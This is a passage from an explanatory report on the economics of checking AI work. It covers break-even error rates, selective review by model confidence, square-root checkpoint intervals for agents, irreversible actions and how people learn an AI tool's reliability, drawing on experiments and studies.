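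In one experiment, management consultants worked faster with AI but were wrong more often. Lijo suggests that this could be because they trusted the AI too much, but the results would have been the same if they had thought little was at stake.

### When the search works differently

The results above depend on the exponential curve, which probably does not fit every kind of checking. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other settings, and worked out how to plan a search with any detection curve.

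People don't usually read a draft at random. Someone who reads line by line doesn't cover the same place twice by accident. If they also recognise every error they reach, their chance of finding a given error rises in proportion to how much they have read, reaching 100% at the end of the draft. The U.S. Coast Guard treats this as the upper limit for an organised search and random search as the lower limit. Most real searches fall in between. For example, a reader who notices half of the errors on each pass finds 50% after one reading and 75% after two, if the second pass is as likely as the first to catch each remaining error.

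If the chance of finding an error rises in a straight line with time spent checking, each minute is equally likely to find one, so if the first minute is worthwhile, all of them are. The best plan is to check everything or nothing, and the threshold is k/(L − R), as for the perfect check at the beginning. A well-informed person who checks then catches every error, so the constant rate of escaped errors disappears too.

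Lijo also tried two other curves in simulations. In one, a search finds many errors quickly but takes very long to find the rest. In the other, the search starts slowly and then speeds up, as it might if the person had to open and understand the source documents first. With both curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed with the quality of the AI.

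The finding about over-trust holds up better. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, people who believe the error rate is lower never check for longer or let fewer errors through, because the value they see in an extra minute of checking is proportional to the error rate they believe in. In 11 of 12 simulated comparisons, over-trust made the work faster and worse, and in the twelfth it made no difference.

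Another assumption is that the person keeps reading after finding an error. If they stop at the first one, the share of answers with an escaped error falls slightly as the AI gets worse, from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. This is because errors can then escape only from drafts in which the person found none, and a worse AI produces fewer of those. A better AI would therefore lead to slightly more escaped errors, until it is good enough that the person stops checking. Stopping early is only realistic if a draft rarely has more than one error. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which models an editor looking for decisive evidence that an idea is good, allows for cases in between, where some of the remaining checks are still necessary after the editor finds that evidence.

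### AI reviewers that choose how much to check

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 sessions with AI agents. Most used the brief on three companies, which contains nine figures from official filings. The filings were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each draft was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or a number with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole draft. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 600.

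In the first experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each level. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most valuable because the reviewer chose it well. A random lookup would have exposed the error only 15% of the time. The best-fitting exponential curve matched these results somewhat better than a straight line, but not closely. It predicts that three lookups would catch 62% of the errors and nine would catch about 95%.

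In the second experiment, described earlier, the reviewer knew the true error rate and switched to full checks near the break-even rate of 4.5%. Average effort rose with the stated error rate, as the search model predicts, but in 96% of 120 reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine.

Checking all or nothing wasn't quite the best policy. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss was about 23 minutes with a single lookup, 27 with a full check and 30 with no check. At 2%, a single lookup would have saved less than a minute. From 10% upwards, a full check had a lower expected loss than one or three lookups, so the reviewer lost little by checking all or nothing. Because nine lookups found every error, the experiment could not show whether escaped errors stay constant when a search has no natural end.

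The third experiment tested over-trust. The true error rate was 30%, but Lijo told some reviewers it was 3%. Those reviewers made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas reviewers who knew the true rate always made at least one. They missed errors in 22.5% of the briefs, while the others missed none. By the time values in the prompt, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of harm.

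The reviewers' choice was reasonable given what they had been told. At an error rate of 3%, using a draft unchecked loses 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. The reviewers were also as careful as before with the lines they read. They missed an error only when they hadn't looked at any line that exposed it.

Warning reviewers did not solve the problem. Lijo told another group that the error rate was 3% but that they should treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Errors escaped in 17.5% of these briefs, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this was a real improvement on 22.5%.

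By contrast, reviewers with no information about the error rate checked every line of 20 drafts by the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 and found nothing to correct, because Haiku had made no mistakes. Both methods produced error-free briefs, but using Haiku to draft and Sonnet to review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

All these results come from one reviewer model whose prompt stated the costs. A person who has to guess the stakes, or an AI reviewer that isn't given prices, may behave very differently. Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. The reviewer caught the error 89% of the time when the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, and so appeared twice, compared with 44% to 67% for other kinds of error.

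### How checking limits the time saved

Even when someone checks for exactly the right length of time, the time spent writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and checking it limits how much faster the AI can make a job. If these steps take a quarter as long as doing the job by hand, the AI can make it at most four times as fast. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, compares this kind of limit to Amdahl's law in computing. Under that law, if a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, the program can't run more than ten times as fast, however many processors share the rest.

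Expert review can put a low limit on how much an AI speeds up a job. In the GDPval benchmark, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that GPT-5 produced its version in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as an expert. Lijo points out that if an expert reviews every draft, the job can be at most 3.56 times as fast as working by hand, even if no draft needs repair. An AI that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7.

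The actual gain was smaller because many drafts failed. If the expert redid each failed draft, the speedup was the 1.12 given earlier. If they kept asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one was good enough, the speedup was 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, this second approach took more than twice as long as working by hand, because its drafts beat the human version only 12.5% of the time and the expert spent so much time reviewing bad ones.

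These data are from 2025, and newer models fail less often. Fewer failures bring the speedup closer to its limit but don't raise the limit, which depends on review time. The 109-minute review time is approximate because it comes from graders who were ranking several pieces of work, not deciding whether to use one. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, although graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts to be catastrophic.

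But review time doesn't have to stay at 109 minutes. In the search model, people check for less time as the AI improves, so the limit on the speedup rises. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes by hand, prompting and waiting take six, and the other numbers match Lijo's example. If people check for the best length of time, the limit is 4.9 at an error rate of 10% and 13 at 1%. If an escaped error leads to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the limits are 3.0 and 4.9, so high-stakes work gains much less from the same improvement in AI.

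*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) provides newer measurements on the same 220 GDPval tasks. Experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time than experts working alone, a speedup of 1.3, including the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Different people worked with and without AI, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. The experts with AI also seem to have produced better work. According to an AI judge, another AI system, GLM 5.2, matched or beat their work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work. The time savings alone may therefore understate how much the AI helped.

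## Choosing which answers a person should check

The models so far use one error rate for all answers to the same kind of task, but some of those answers are more likely to be wrong than others. A person who can tell which ones should apply the break-even rule to each answer's own probability of error instead of the average.

Suppose an AI produces 100 answers, of which 80 have a 1% chance of being wrong and 20 have a 16% chance. The average error rate is 4%. As in the original example, a perfect check takes 10 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a wrong answer leads to a loss of 600 minutes.

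| Plan | Checking (minutes) | Repairs (minutes) | Escaped errors (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Check all 100 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Check only the risky 20 | 200 | 32 | 480 | 712 |

Because the average error rate of 4% is above the break-even rate of 1.7%, someone who knows only the average should check everything. That is far better than checking nothing, but it wastes 328 minutes on the 80 safer answers, whose error rate is below break-even. Checking only the 20 risky answers misses an average of 0.8 errors per 100 answers, but finding those errors would take more time than it would save.

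Sorting the answers matters even more when checks are unreliable. With the imperfect check described earlier, which finds 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers, checking all 100 answers saves 76 minutes compared with checking none, while checking only the risky 20 saves 1,021 minutes.

Sorting answers by their chance of being wrong helps only if it changes which ones a person checks. If 80 answers each had a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the other 20 each had a 10% chance, the average would still be 4%, but with a perfect check every answer would be worth checking, so there would be no reason to sort them.

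### An experiment with fact-checkers

A person can use the AI's own confidence to find the risky answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this online in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and updated the experiment with newer AI models in August 2026. Participants in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, without searching the web. Estimates of 90% and 10% amount to answering "true" and "false" respectively, each with a 10% chance of error.

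Participants could search the web and learned the right answer after each judgement. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies for dividing the work between people and AI.

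In the first stage, people were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the AI alone (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure. At an estimate of 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by accepting the AI's answer.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Some reduction makes sense, because a confident answer is less likely to contain an error. But people still overruled confident answers too often.

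The main reason seems to be that participants trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how much weight participants gave the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, and it needs extra assumptions about how people form beliefs. Professionals may also behave differently. An earlier study they cite found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident.

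### Predicting the best division of work

There are too many ways of dividing work between people and AI to test them all. Agarwal and colleagues get around this with what economists call a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that contains everything needed for a particular decision. Here it is a curve, V(x), which gives the share of cases people get right when they see an AI estimate of x. The method works as follows:

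1. Show people the AI's estimate for many cases and record how often they are right at each value of x. This gives V(x).
2. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let the AI decide wherever it is more accurate.
3. For the remaining cases, use the shape of the curve to decide how much of the AI's estimate to show.
4. Predict the accuracy of any policy by averaging over the cases, using V(x) for those that people decide and the AI's accuracy for the rest.

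The third step depends on whether the curve is convex, meaning that it lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. In the experiment, V was about 73% at an estimate of 24%, 64% at 57% and 79% at 81%. If a system mixed cases from the two ends and told people only that 57% of the mixed statements were true, their predicted accuracy would be 64%, compared with about 76% if they saw the separate estimates. With a convex curve, showing people the exact estimate is always at least as good as showing them an average of several estimates.

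A different curve could lead to a different policy. If people stopped making an effort whenever they saw a confident estimate, hiding some estimates could improve accuracy.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on how the system chose the cases. If that holds, researchers can predict how well a new policy will work without knowing why people respond as they do. The second stage tested these predictions.

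| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimate levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
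| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them.

The best policy gave people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69%, a little under half of the total. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Compared with having people decide everything with the AI's help, it was 2.6 points more accurate and took less than half as much human time.

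Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The curve is nearly flat in that range, so knowing whether the estimate was 40% or 60% hardly affected how often people were right. Most of the benefit came from choosing which statements to give people.

People took over only when the AI had at least a 31% chance of being wrong, far above the 1.7% break-even rate in the running example. The threshold was this high because people often made mistakes themselves, so their judgement was better than the AI's only when the AI was very uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues considered only accuracy when choosing the policy. If they had also put a price on people's time, people would have judged even fewer statements.

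### What changes with a better AI

Because V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's estimates without running another experiment. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, was right on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

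At that rate, a person prevents an average of about 0.03 errors per statement checked. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the person's time costs less than about 3% of the loss from an error. In the running example, that amount pays for about 17 minutes, so a ten-minute review would still be worthwhile.

These figures may understate Sol's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol's answer differed from the official one and found that 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous. The prediction also assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's.

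### When confidence is a good guide

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 99% of the answers with a score of 99% should be correct. If the 80 safer answers in the opening example were actually wrong 3% of the time instead of 1%, leaving them unchecked would waste 616 minutes compared with checking everything, instead of saving 328.

An AI's raw confidence scores can be corrected using past answers whose accuracy is known. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. The participants saw only the corrected scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with raw ones. A correction can go out of date when the tasks or the model change.

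Selective checking is useful only if the AI's confidence scores differ between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are likely to be wrong. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An AI that is wrong 4% of the time and reports 96% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a person can't use its scores to find the risky answers.

Even with good scores, the stakes may be highest where the AI is most confident. Suppose an error in any of the 80 safer answers would waste 6,000 minutes instead of 600. The break-even error rate for those answers falls to 0.17%, below their actual rate of 1%, so all of them are worth checking. On average, leaving them unchecked would lose 4,800 minutes, while checking and repairing them would take 808. The fact-checking experiment avoided this problem by treating every mistake as equally bad. Most other work requires estimating both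 the error rate and the loss from an error for each answer.

### Models that guess

An AI can also warn people about a risky answer by admitting that it doesn't know, but many leading models often guess instead. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), a report from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives "hallucination rates" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

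Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate on the page for its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. These figures are not overall error rates, because they leave out the questions the model answered correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or just under 5% of all questions. Excluding partial answers and refusals, about 7% of its answers were wrong, which is the figure to compare with a break-even rate. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on about 17% of all questions and in about 21% of the answers it gave.

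Even those figures don't apply directly to everyday work, because the latest version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy for the models. The hallucination rate is more useful as a warning about relying on a model to admit ignorance. When Carbon failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one only about one time in nine, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra did so more than half the time. Someone who checks only when the model says it is unsure would therefore miss a larger share of the questions it can't answer with Astra than with Carbon. Astra's confidence scores could still be useful, because the hallucination rate doesn't measure whether a model assigns suitably low probabilities to its guesses.

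### Finding confident errors

A serious objection to selective checking is that nobody finds out when the confident answers are wrong. If people check only the 20 riskiest answers in each batch of 100, every error they find comes from that group. The error rate among the other 80 could rise from 1% to 5% without their records changing. They would also have no data for correcting the AI's confidence scores on those answers.

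One solution is to check a few confident answers at random. Checking four of the 80 takes an average of 16 minutes longer than checking none, a small part of the 328 minutes saved by skipping all 80. The choice has to be random because people who pick the answers that look suspicious will keep missing errors in the answers that look fine.

Such a small sample is slow to reveal a rise in errors. If the error rate among the confident answers rose to 5%, finding the first error would take an average of 20 random checks, or five batches. By then, errors in the unchecked answers would have wasted about 7,400 minutes more than checking those answers would have taken. A larger share is therefore worth checking at first, or after a change of model, until there is enough evidence to estimate the error rate.

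It may also help to hide the AI's confidence from the person doing these random checks. In the fact-checking experiment, when people could see the AI's estimate, they spent about seven seconds less on statements the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true.

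## Placing checks in a task of many steps

AI agents carry out long chains of actions, such as searching a shop's website, comparing prices and filling a basket. Each action builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. The person in charge has to decide how often to stop the agent and check its work.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a person checks every n steps and each check takes k minutes. Checking then costs k/n minutes per step. The agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and a step takes t minutes. An error is equally likely to occur anywhere between two checks, so on average the agent wastes about n/2 steps before the next check reveals it. Redoing them costs an average of ent/2 minutes per step. The total cost per step is

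k/n + ent/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2k/(et))

If a check takes two minutes, a step takes one minute and the agent errs on 1% of steps, the best interval between checks is √(4/0.01), or 20 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.25%, the best interval is 40 steps. An agent that errs a quarter as often therefore needs half as many checks.

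| Steps between checks | Checking per 100 steps (minutes) | Rework per 100 steps at e = 1% (minutes) | Total at e = 1% | Total at e = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 12.5 |

The exact interval between checks matters little. Checking twice or half as often as the best schedule raises the total by only 25%, and an estimate of the error rate would have to be off by a factor of four to put the interval off by that much.

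Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) traces it to a 1974 paper by J. W. Young. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an agent's mistake spoils the work that follows it, but the average loss in both cases is half an interval. The formula is reliable only if an interval rarely contains more than one error. At an error rate of 10%, it gives an interval of about six steps, and nearly half of those intervals would contain an error, so the result is only a rough guide.

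The rule also assumes that a check shows where the agent first went wrong. If it shows only that something is wrong, the agent has to redo every step since the last check. Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval is then about √(k/(et)), or 14 steps instead of 20. They tested their version on 16-step chains of arithmetic, using a program to check the work of GPT-6 Astra, which got about 5% of steps wrong. When they set the cost of a check at 1, 4 and 16 times that of a step, the cheapest of the intervals they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had predicted.

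### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. On four of the tasks, people checked only at the end. They usually went through the same stages:

1. Confirmation: compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it looks wrong, go back to the start and read through the steps until they find the first mistake.
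3. Correction: tell the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that point.

All 40 trials included the first stage, 35 the second and 33 the third. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues built a scheduling model on this pattern. Unlike the square-root rule, it includes diagnosis time, which grows with the number of steps since the last check. The model works backwards from the final step, which always has a check. For each earlier step, it calculates the expected time to finish the task with each possible next checkpoint and selects the quickest option. Each step can have its own error rate, so the checkpoints need not be evenly spaced. In a simulated 16-step task with four risky steps in the middle, the model placed checks closer together there.

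The best number of checks falls sharply as the agent becomes more reliable. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model's best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer. The number drops quickly once reliability passes 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. The square-root rule gives a similar result at 99%. With the same times for a check and a step, it gives an interval of 14 steps, which is too long to fit a second check into the task. About 15% of runs would still contain an error, and the final check would have to catch it.

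Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the agent's assumed accuracy in the model was 87.5% to 93% per step. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming results but less time diagnosing errors, and the agent had less work to redo. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints.

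Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The average saving in real use would probably be smaller than 13.5%, because every pair of trials contained an error. At the reliability assumed in the model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with other ways of placing checks. In simulations, the best schedules with randomly placed checks were only slightly slower, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position.

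### What people miss when they look

A checkpoint helps only if the person notices the error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 technology-company employees in each. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser and displays a trace, a log of its plan, actions and screenshots.

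In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

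The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step.

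For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each item to its evidence. New participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, four with the old interface and four with the new one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Participants' average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and it rose most among people who had accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be due to chance.

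The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements were right answers that people no longer rejected. The new interface made checking faster and reduced false alarms, but the detection probability, d, stayed at 54%.

A check that misses errors calls for a shorter interval. If every check has the same chance of finding an error that earlier ones missed, the error lasts for an average of n(1/d − 1/2) steps, and the best interval becomes

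n = √(k/(et(1/d − 1/2)))

When d is 54%, this shortens the interval in the 1% example from 20 steps to 12. But someone who missed an error because the process looked reasonable may miss it again at the next check.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The square-root rule counts only the time needed to redo work, so it leaves out harm that redoing work can't repair, such as an agent emailing a confidential file to a stranger. For actions that are hard or impossible to undo, the break-even rule applies to the single action. Suppose an agent is about to delete files that would take 6,000 minutes to recreate, and there is a 0.25% chance that it has picked the wrong ones. A two-minute check before the deletion avoids an average loss of 15 minutes, while the next scheduled check, perhaps 40 steps later, would be too late to avoid any of it.

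A check before an irreversible action has to cover every step since the last check, because the action may depend on an earlier mistake. If each step has a 1% error rate, there is an 18% chance that the agent has made a mistake after 20 steps. One solution is to bring the next scheduled check forward to just before the irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking for approval only afterwards as "notification rather than control". Approving a plan at the start isn't enough either, because the person can't yet see details such as the account number on a payment.

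It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly the state before an action. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo a disclosure. Delay can also make an action harder to reverse, because restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work.

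Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 of them (21%) in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions gave a higher rating to 67 of the 148 tools in a sample. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and found that sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of interruptions. Their system, which uses reversibility, would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data.

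An agent can keep working while it waits for approval of an action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends pausing only the steps that depend on that action.

### Errors that stay hidden until the end

The square-root rule also fails when an error can't be seen halfway through. In three trials of the cooking game, Zhou and colleagues found that people noticed an unexpected result but could not identify the first mistake. They had expected the agent, which kept going, to correct itself. If an error shows only in the finished result, earlier checks take time and find nothing. The fastest plan is then to check once at the end and keep saved copies of earlier stages to return to.

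Those copies may contain the error too. Aupy and colleagues modelled a ten-day supercomputer job that kept only its three latest copies and where errors were discovered some time after they happened. When saving took ten minutes, the formula recommended a copy about every 100 minutes, and the risk of having no clean copy left was about 1 in 2,600. When saving took one minute, it recommended a copy about every 35 minutes, and the risk rose to about one in two because the computer was more likely to overwrite its last clean copy before the error was discovered. Checking the work before each save removes this risk if the check is reliable. Otherwise, it makes sense to keep a copy from before the agent started until the final result has passed its check.

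### The cost of being interrupted

The time per check, k, has to include the interruption as well as the reading. Reading time doesn't affect the best interval if it grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the person reads every step once wherever the checks fall. The best interval depends on the fixed time each check takes to break off other work, open the agent's trace and remember what the task was. If this takes eight minutes instead of two, the best interval in the 1% example doubles from 20 steps to 40. If it took no time, it would be best to check after every step, as Zhao and colleagues note.

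Long gaps between checks are useful only if the person can do something else in the meantime. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch errors, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended. They also couldn't predict whether a run would take seconds or an hour. The square-root rule leaves out this lost time. If steps take a minute each, a check every five steps leaves gaps too short for most other work, so supervising the agent may take up nearly the whole running time.

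Grouping questions can reduce the number of interruptions. Two participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked to get the agent's clarifying questions all at once. The person then makes the fixed effort of handling an interruption only once. But if the agent guesses while it waits to ask, a wrong guess will spoil more steps.

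## Learning how reliable the AI is by checking it

Checking an AI's answer can catch an error in it, and also helps the person learn how often the AI is wrong. The break-even rule includes only the benefit of catching errors, so a person who follows it may skip a check that would be worth making for what they would learn about the AI's reliability.

### When a losing check is worth making

Suppose someone starts using a new AI tool. From experience with similar tools, they think there is a 70% chance that it errs on 1% of answers and a 30% chance that it errs on 10%. A perfect check takes 30 minutes, and catching an error saves 590 minutes (L − R), so the break-even error rate is 5.1%. Checking is worthwhile if the tool errs on 10% of answers but not if it errs on 1%.

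The weighted average of the two rates is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. A check therefore saves 0.037 × 590 = 21.8 minutes on average but takes 30, so it loses about 8 minutes. Someone with only one answer to use should skip the check.

With many answers to come, it can pay to check the first 20 and then decide whether to check all the rest or none of them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The 20 checks lose an average of 20 × 8.17 = 163 minutes.
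2. If they turn up no errors, the chance that the tool errs on 10% of answers falls from 30% to 6%. After one error it is 41%, and after two it is 89%. More checking saves time only if this chance is above 45%, so the person should continue after two or more errors and otherwise stop.
3. A tool that errs on 10% of answers makes at least two errors in 20 answers 61% of the time. A tool that errs on 1% does so 1.7% of the time.
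4. Each later check saves an average of 29 minutes with the worse tool and wastes 24.1 minutes with the better one. The average gain per later answer is 0.3 × 0.61 × 29 − 0.7 × 0.017 × 24.1, or 5.0 minutes.
5. Dividing 163 by 5.0 shows that the plan pays if at least 33 answers follow.

A simpler rule is to keep checking after even one error, but this is worthwhile only if there are at least 36 later answers. The table uses the better of the two rules for each number of initial checks.

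| Answers checked at the start | Average loss on these checks (minutes) | Continue if errors found are at least | Gain per later answer (minutes) | Later answers needed to pay | Net gain over 200 answers (minutes) | Net gain over 1,000 answers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 1 | 2.7 | 15 | 490 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 82 | 1 | 4.1 | 21 | 690 | 3,900 |
| 20 | 163 | 2 | 5.0 | 33 | 740 | 4,700 |
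| 50 | 409 | 3 | 7.5 | 55 | 720 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 817 | 5 | 8.4 | 97 | 30 | 6,800 |

The longer someone expects to use the tool, the more checks they should make at the start. Beyond a certain point, they learn little from extra checks. Someone who knew the true error rate without doing any checks would gain only 8.7 minutes per later answer, and 100 checks achieve almost all of that gain.

A person can do even better by deciding after each check whether to keep checking. After one error in 20 answers, for example, the next check loses only about 2 minutes on average, a small loss if hundreds of answers remain.

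### Why a wrong belief can last

Someone who applies the break-even rule to each answer separately would never check this tool, because at their estimated error rate of 3.7%, each check loses 8 minutes on average. Without checks, their estimate stays the same, so they have no more reason to check the next answer. If the tool actually errs on 10% of answers, they lose 29 minutes per answer for as long as they use it.

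Checking the first 20 answers reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A tool that gets 10% of answers wrong has a 39% chance of making at most one error in those 20. The person then stops checking and may never learn the tool's true error rate.

Trusting the tool too little tends to correct itself. Someone who wrongly believes that the tool errs on 10% of answers checks all of them, finds few errors and changes their mind. Over-trust is therefore likely to last longer than under-trust, and it also does more harm per answer, as the search model showed.

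A person can eventually learn from missed errors that the AI is worse than they thought, if anyone traces the errors back to it. Continuing to check a few answers at random, as described earlier, is more dependable. If the AI errs on 1% of answers, checking one answer in 20 wastes about 1.2 minutes per answer.

Under-trust can also last if it leads people to ignore the AI's answers instead of checking them.

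### Learning only from cases that lead to action

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine and tries to work out whether its judgement is better than their own. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to perform biopsies. For each patient, the doctor forms an opinion, sees the machine's recommendation and performs a biopsy if the patient seems likely enough to need one. Only a biopsy shows whether the machine was right, so the doctor updates their trust in it only after performing one.

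*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls this "verification bias". A recruiter who screens applicants with AI has the same problem, because they see how the people they hired perform but not how the people they rejected would have performed.

The machine in the model is either better or worse than the doctor. If the doctor knew which, she would follow a better machine whenever the two disagreed and ignore a worse one. Suppose a better machine flags 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 10% of those who don't, while a worse one flags 70% and 30%. Each correct flag then multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 90/70, or about 1.29. Each false alarm divides those odds by three, which more than cancels four correct flags.

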